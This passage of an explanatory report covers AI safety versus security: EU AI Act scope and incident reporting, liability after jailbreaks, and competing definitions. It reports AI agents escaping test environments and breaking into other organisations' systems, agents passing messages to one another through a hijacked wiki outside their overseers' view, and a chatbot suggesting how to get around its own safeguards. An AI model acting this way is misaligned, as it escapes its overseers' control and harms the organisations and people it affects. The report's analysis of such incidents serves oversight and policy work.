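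| **Usual deadline** | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |

Even the European rules have a gap for strange behaviour that does no obvious damage. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that nobody had shown any measurable harm, so it was unclear which deadline applied, if any. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not disclose when. Outside researchers had found the posts, so a deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident would not have helped until those researchers reported them.

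### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already in talks with both companies. By early September, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies around the world, MLex (2026) reported.

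The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had handed over voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models. Under security, the Office asked whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of, whereas a traditional security questionnaire would cover how the company keeps intruders out.

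As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission had not opened a formal case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the marking rules, and a company can be fined for refusing an information request or giving misleading answers. Lawyers disagree about whether the Office can do more than issue fines. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex that it can't, and that it cannot keep a model off the European market. That seems too pessimistic, because Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine.

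### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

The harder legal question is whether the AI Act applied to these tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI has said that the model with the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model.

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because those rules apply to companies whose models are already on the market. Küsters sees this as a structural fault, because developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release, when the law is weakest and an escape may be most likely. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators examine accidents on both test and commercial flights.

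One argument that the EU AI Act does apply is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and a model that attacks a real company is operating in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an accidental escape well.

A more promising argument is that a company can bring a model within the law by using it internally. The law firm Weil reads the Act's recitals and the Commission's guidance as excluding a purely internal model only if it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights. An internal model that helps build or test a commercial one might fail the first condition, and one that breaks into a database of personal records might fail the second. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume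 that the Act does not cover models they never release.

The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He believes that the risk begins when the technology exists, not when the public can buy it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that has left its test environment. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

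Anthropic's case may turn out differently from OpenAI's. Two of the Claude models involved, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, are commercial models, so the outcome depends largely on whether each test took place before or after release.

The difficulty was foreseeable. Kwon and Casper (January 2026) reviewed AI laws that governments had passed or proposed the year before, and found that unclear scope could leave internal systems uncovered. Product safety law commonly applies from when customers can buy a product, because that is when a faulty kettle, for example, becomes dangerous, but security engineers have to protect a model as soon as it is worth stealing. The European code follows the security approach, since its signatories promise to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the Act turns out not to cover these tests, OpenAI and Anthropic will have promised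 more by signing the code than the law required.

### Who is liable after a jailbreak?

Regulators can fine a developer, but a person harmed by an AI system may want compensation. Qi and colleagues suggest that a court might treat a safety failure and a security failure differently. If a company releases a chatbot with no safeguards and it causes harm, the company could be liable in the United States, with some caveats. If the company followed best practice but a user deliberately bypassed the safeguards to commit a crime, the court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company's conduct and the harm to the victim.

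The reasoning comes from the law of negligence. A claimant has to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness legally caused the harm. If someone else's deliberate act comes between the carelessness and the harm, a court may treat that act as the real cause, especially if the company could not have foreseen it. Qi and colleagues add that nobody has a complete defence against jailbreaks, so a developer can argue that there was no settled standard to breach.

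This reasoning gives developers a reason to install safeguards but a weaker reason to make them hard to break. It also becomes less convincing as attacks become easier to foresee. A landlord who leaves a front door broken for a year cannot easily call a burglary unforeseeable, and by 2026 every developer knew that people would try to jailbreak its models. The claim that no standard exists has also weakened. American courts do not have to follow the European code, but a claimant could point out that most leading American developers have signed a promise to make their safeguards robust to attack.

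For defective products, the European Union has since rejected part of the argument. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 13, a manufacturer is no less liable for a defective product when a third party's act also contributed to the harm. The recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. The victim still has to prove that the product was defective, and a jailbreak that took experts weeks to find might not prove it. The directive also does not cover information as such, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is part of the product. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove.

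One US lawsuit directly concerns bypassed safeguards. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. The company replied that the death resulted at least partly from misuse of ChatGPT, and cited terms of use that forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. According to the parents, ChatGPT itself had suggested that their son could get the information by saying it was for a story. The case does not fit either of Qi and colleagues' examples. A teenager in distress who rewords a question is not much like a criminal who attacks a safeguard, and the argument that a bypass breaks the causal link is weaker if the model explained how to do it.

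California has also barred a defence that the paper did not consider. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether its own conduct caused it. The law would matter if one of the organisations that Claude broke into sued under Californian law. Anthropic could not blame an intruder, because no user had bypassed a safeguard. The dispute would probably be about the open internet connection and whether Anthropic or Irregular should have checked it.

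## How was the argument received, and who disagrees?

The paper by Qi and colleagues has drawn little direct debate, and most of the serious disagreement comes from people who were writing about other subjects. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where one co-author works, lists it as a 2024 technical report. *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff of Ohio State University, still cited it as a preprint in June 2025. The paper has no experiments for other researchers to replicate, and the quiet reception may mean either that they found its point obvious or that they ignored it.

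The definitions have spread partly through the teaching of one co-author, Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. She used them in a December 2025 lecture, according to the notes in *Towards Building Safe & Secure Agentic AI* (2025). Lau (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, gave nearly the same wording to students at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Lau credits an earlier lecture by Song and does not list the paper among the sources, so this is weak evidence that anyone outside the original group chose the definitions after weighing alternatives.

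Lau's slides also show that the vocabulary was still unsettled a year after the paper. One slide defines safety and security as separate aims. A later one, based on other material, lists security as one of several robustness problems, alongside unfamiliar conditions and safe exploration, and notes that people sometimes count it as part of safety. Lau also presents Google's safety framework, in which "security mitigations" stop thieves from copying a model's weights and "deployment mitigations", such as safety training and filters, stop people from misusing the model.

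That last usage, in which security means guarding a laboratory's model, creates a misunderstanding that Qi and colleagues did not discuss. They worried that a regulator who heard "safety" would leave out attackers. But a regulator who asks for better "security" may get better-protected servers when they wanted better resistance to jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 comes close to this narrow meaning. Lin, Sun and Shroff quote it as defining security as resilience to "technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of the underlying model's source code". The report does cover malicious use, but under safety. A rule that named what to protect, whether the weights or the refusals, would be clear under any of these definitions.

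Engineers outside AI research agree with the paper's diagnosis. McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, traces safety engineering to the 1950s and cyber security to the 1960s. McDermid writes that specialists have long known that a security flaw can put people in danger, yet the two disciplines have not been well integrated.

### Sorting risks by intent

Lin, Sun and Shroff follow the paper most closely. They agree that terms are used inconsistently and that safety often depends on security, but they distinguish the two by whether someone intends harm, rather than by whether the harm falls on the system or on the world. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

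They support this with the example of the noisy line, where a checksum catches random errors but only a code made with a secret key catches a forger. Each danger, they argue, has its own toolbox. The toolboxes overlap more than the example suggests, however. A message authentication code catches noise as well as forgery, since almost any change to the message will make the code wrong. What it cannot do is repair the damage. Suppose noise flips one bit in 10,000 at random, and the message is 10,000 bits long. The chance that it arrives intact is

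$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37$$

A receiver who accepts only messages with a valid authentication code would therefore reject about 63% of the genuine ones. An error-correcting code, which Lin, Sun and Shroff class as a safety tool, adds enough redundancy for the receiver to repair the flipped bits before checking for forgery. Engineers need both tools on the same message, so the example supports joint work more than it supports a firm boundary between safety and security.

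The two sets of definitions give different answers in some cases:

| Case | Sorted by where the harm falls (Qi and colleagues) | Sorted by intent (Lin, Sun and Shroff) |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker corrupts the training data of a hospital's diagnostic tool, which then misreads scans | A security failure that leads to a safety failure | A security failure that leads to a safety failure |
| A propagandist asks a chatbot for persuasive articles and gets them without a jailbreak | Safety | Security |
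| A programming error shows one patient's records to another patient | Safety, though confidentiality is on the security list | Safety, though patient privacy is on the security list |

They disagree outright only about the propagandist. Lin, Sun and Shroff list deliberate misuse, including disinformation, under security. But their formal definitions, read literally, put the propagandist's case in neither field, because security covers attacks on the AI system, which the propagandist has not attacked, and safety covers unintended harm, whereas this harm is intended. The case could count as safety if "unintended" means unintended by the developer, but then the harm from every successful attack would count as safety too.

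Sorting by intent does not solve the problem that Qi and colleagues' scheme has with accidental leaks. Under Lin, Sun and Shroff's definitions, the records error is also a safety problem, yet they list patient privacy as a security task.

Sorting risks by intent helps a company choose its defences. A propagandist will rephrase a request after a refusal, so the company wants people who are used to opponents that adapt. Sorting by intent is less useful just after something goes wrong. A doctor who sees a misread scan can't tell whether poor training data or sabotage caused it, and may not find out for months. Under Qi and colleagues' scheme, the hospital can immediately record that patients are at risk and leave the question of motive to investigators.

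Qi and colleagues mostly describe how security breaches can lead to harm, but Lin, Sun and Shroff also describe how safety flaws can give attackers an opening. A model that accepts whatever it reads is easier to hijack with hidden instructions, and people who spread disinformation can exploit a predictable bias. A fix for one flaw may also introduce another that attackers then find.

Lin, Sun and Shroff hope that a clear boundary will help funders direct money to particular risks. The National Science Foundation's safety programme shows a danger in this, because its clear boundary excluded research on attackers. But the three researchers still want the two fields to work together. They recommend mixed teams and testing for both accidental failures and vulnerabilities, so they agree with Qi and colleagues on what a risk plan should contain.

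### Threats as one kind of hazard

Khlaaf's alternative, which predates the paper by 14 months, would often put the security analysis inside the safety assessment by treating a threat as one kind of hazard. Khlaaf defines a threat as an event that could damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A risk is a hazard together with how severe the harm would be and how likely it is.

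Assessors rate each hazard with a number from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) for severity and a letter from A (frequent) to E (improbable) for likelihood. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier trained on too few pictures of darker skin may miss a cancer or call it benign. Khlaaf rates this 2B (critical and probable). The developers would try to reduce the risk, rate it again, and repeat until they had dealt with every risk they considered unacceptable.

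Assessors use the operational design domain, a description of the conditions a system is meant for, to decide where to look. Khlaaf's version has five headings: the application, the people involved, the "vector" or route by which harm arises, protected characteristics such as race and age, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through the combinations. For the skin-cancer tool, under the heading that covers training data, they could ask whether the pictures include enough patients with dark skin and whether an outsider could have tampered with them. The accident and the attack then appear in the same table, with the same patients listed as those harmed.

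Qi and colleagues have a good reply about the letter in the rating, which stands for likelihood. If one odd phrase makes a medical chatbot recommend a fatal dose, but patients almost never type it, the assessors rate the hazard 1E. If somebody then posts the phrase online as a dare, the rating should be 1A, although nothing about the chatbot has changed. Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating likelihoods for AI systems is an unsolved problem and leaves it for other work. Adversaries make this estimate much harder. The assessors could assume the worst and give every known attack an A, but then the letter would no longer help them decide which attack to deal with first. They would need a separate estimate of how much skill, access and money each attack takes, which is what threat modelling is for.

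Qi and colleagues could also point to the difference between risk assessment and risk management. Khlaaf describes risk management as an organisation's continuing effort to handle all its risks, with risk assessment as one component, and writes only about assessment. A company could include threat modelling in its safety assessment, as Khlaaf suggests, and still need a plan for a thief who copies its model without harming any customers. Khlaaf does count money among the assets that safety protects, but defines safety by the system's effects on its surroundings, which would exclude the theft of the system itself.

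So the two positions are close on threats, but they differ more over alignment, which Qi and colleagues put on their safety list and Khlaaf leaves out of safety altogether. Khlaaf regards alignment as a kind of system requirement, which states what people want the system to do. For example, a self-driving car might be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force other road users to speed up, brake or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car that makes a cyclist brake harder than that meets the system requirement if it reaches its lane, but it violates the safety requirement. Developers who treat the two requirements as the same can call a system safe just because it does what they built it to do.

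This dispute is partly about what "alignment" means. Qi and colleagues define it to include avoiding harmful side effects, so a car aligned in their sense would not cut in. But Khlaaf's warning still applies to any developer who cites a model's good score on following human intentions as proof that the model will not hurt people.

Khlaaf also objects to how AI developers use the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers usually use the term to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful and later retraining it. Khlaaf thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would be better names, because the exercise explores what harm the model might do and does not measure how ready anyone is to fight off an attack.

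Qi and colleagues largely agree on the substance, since they treat the prompts that red teams collect as a fixed sample for training, which they themselves class as a safety method. The intrusions of 2026 suggest that the older meaning of red teaming is worth keeping. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old transcripts. A red team in Khlaaf's sense would have asked beforehand whether anyone would notice that a model had left its test environment, a question that testing with hostile prompts could not have settled.

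### How safe is safe enough?

In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign a Paris summit declaration that called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, Axios reported. Experts told Axios that treating AI safety mainly as a security matter could be risky because a narrow definition might leave out bias. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reply that power plants are reliable because engineers worried about safety.

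Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and made it meaningless. They mainly object that nobody has publicly settled how much risk from AI is acceptable. They contrast this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found formal risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should be no more dangerous than the risks people routinely accept in daily life, or roughly 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate the risks and let others decide which to accept.

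This criticism applies to the paper by Qi and colleagues, who recommend that a plan cover safety and security but do not propose a level of risk at which a developer should stop. Two companies could follow their advice, find the same danger, and make opposite decisions about releasing a model. The European code has a similar problem, since it lets developers set their own thresholds.

Even adding up harm in a plan involves a choice that is not technical. Suppose one fault disables 365 people for a day each, and another disables one person for a year. Someone who simply added the days would rank the two equally, since both total 365. Starr described a way of valuing individual risk in which each further day counts for more than the last, which makes the second fault worse. Knowing whether the cause was an accident or an attack does not determine which ranking is right.

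Engineers in other fields often express a threshold as a safety integrity level, which limits how often a protective system may fail when needed. At level 1, the lowest, it may fail between 1% and 10% of the time. At level 4, the range is 0.001% to 0.01%. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers let through 4.4% of synthetic jailbreaks, which would put them at level 1 if jailbreaks were like the ordinary emergencies the scale was designed for.

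An attacker can keep trying and can choose the prompts that work, so a threshold for an AI safeguard would have to specify the attacker as well as the failure rate. It could perhaps be the chance that a skilled team gets through in a week. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that developers need a number from outside the company, and Qi and colleagues' point about threat models explains why the existing scale can't supply it on its own.

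Khlaaf and Myers West find a similar confusion in "safety cases". Traditionally, a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Society sets the target first, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework derives a target for robustness from the safety case itself, which lets the developer choose the standard its own system must meet.

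Like the Princeton-led group, Khlaaf and Myers West oppose putting security threats ahead of safety hazards. They warn that doing so will make national security worse, because failures of one kind cause failures of the other. If armed forces build on commercial models, for instance, anyone who can tamper with the commercial supply chain may be able to reach military systems. That tampering could cause an error that sends a weapon to the wrong place.

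Much of the rest of their paper is about defence policy, where "security" means protecting a country. They oppose using general-purpose models to choose military targets, and they reject the argument that a race with China justifies hurrying. One of their examples is an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phones to estimate how many civilians were in an area. It missed people whose phones were switched off and children who had no phone. By Qi and colleagues' definitions, this is a safety failure because no attacker was involved, even though the system was built for national security. Qi and colleagues' framework was not designed to address whether an army should use such a system at all.

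Parts of the criticism are now out of date. Khlaaf and Myers West considered the idea that models might act against their developers' safety measures speculative and too vague to test. A year later, several companies' models had broken into real systems during tests, and investigators could replay the incidents and measure how often the models carried on. This evidence makes the idea less speculative, but it also makes the lack of an agreed threshold harder to excuse.

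### Reassurance without guarantees

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), of Charles University in Prague, study how institutions talk about danger and raise a different objection. In *Security practices in AI development*, they ask why people accept companies' claims that their models are safe. They argue that the companies' methods do not justify these claims. In their view, when companies train a model on human preferences, test it with a red team and announce a research programme, they create an impression of control that the results do not support.

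Spelda and Stritecky call this "securitization", a term from security studies. They use the version that the political scientist Didier Bigo developed for subjects such as migration and terrorism, in which organisations manage public unease through routines that give them the authority to say what is secure. This meaning of "security" is different from a model's defences or a nation's. Spelda and Stritecky even call alignment training a "security tool", although Qi and colleagues classify it as safety.

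Spelda and Stritecky begin the technical half of their argument with ordinary software. Each yes-or-no branch in a program can double the number of routes through it, so a program with 300 independent branches has $2^{300}$ routes, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Nobody can test them all, so testers have to run a sample and predict the rest from assumptions about where the untested errors are. Language models accept an even wider range of inputs. Spelda and Stritecky add that people give inconsistent feedback in training, that a model may generalise from it wrongly, and that customers can undo the result. For the last point, they cite Qi's earlier fine-tuning experiments, in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to break a model's alignment.

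All this shows that testing cannot guarantee safety, which few engineers would dispute. But tests can reveal that one bridge, drug or chatbot is much worse than another, as the jailbreak comparisons have done for chatbots, so it does not follow that testing is mostly for show.

The political half is harder to check. Spelda and Stritecky note that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump's administration rescinded in January 2025, gave red teaming a prominent role. They think it more likely that this reflected the companies' success in presenting their own product development as a safety measure than useful cooperation between government and industry. Their evidence, the companies' announcements and the text of the order, fits this account, but it would also fit a simpler one in which officials asked for red teaming because they had nothing better.

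Their worry still applies to Qi and colleagues' recommendation, perhaps more than to any other proposal in this debate, because so much of it is about what a plan should state. A developer could write one chapter on safety and another on security, give its red team a carefully worded threat model, and publish it all without making the product any harder to abuse. Separate results for ordinary use and for attacks would make this harder to hide, but they would not settle who decides which attacks to test.

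Spelda and Stritecky take up that last question. Red teams often consist of academics, company staff and people hired through online job platforms, who may overlook harms to groups they do not belong to. The people whose preferences are used to train the model may do the same. Qi and colleagues say that safety work needs an understanding of society, but they leave open whether the people at risk should have a say in what gets tested.

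Spelda and Stritecky's remedy is to rely less on general-purpose models and more on small models that each do a narrow range of tasks. Their examples are a model LinkedIn built to match candidates with jobs and one for ordering the hardware behind Microsoft's cloud service. A narrow model has fewer uses to test, the people it affects are easier to identify and consult, and the agency that already regulates hiring could supervise a hiring model. Their proposal is close to Khlaaf's demand for a defined operating domain, though they start from a very different position.

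The developers of these small models reported that the models cost less than larger ones and did as well or better on the tasks in question. They did not compare the models' safety, and Spelda and Stritecky say only that the small ones are "arguably" more manageable. A hiring model may still treat applicants unfairly, and applicants may hide instructions in their CVs, so its owner would have to check for both.
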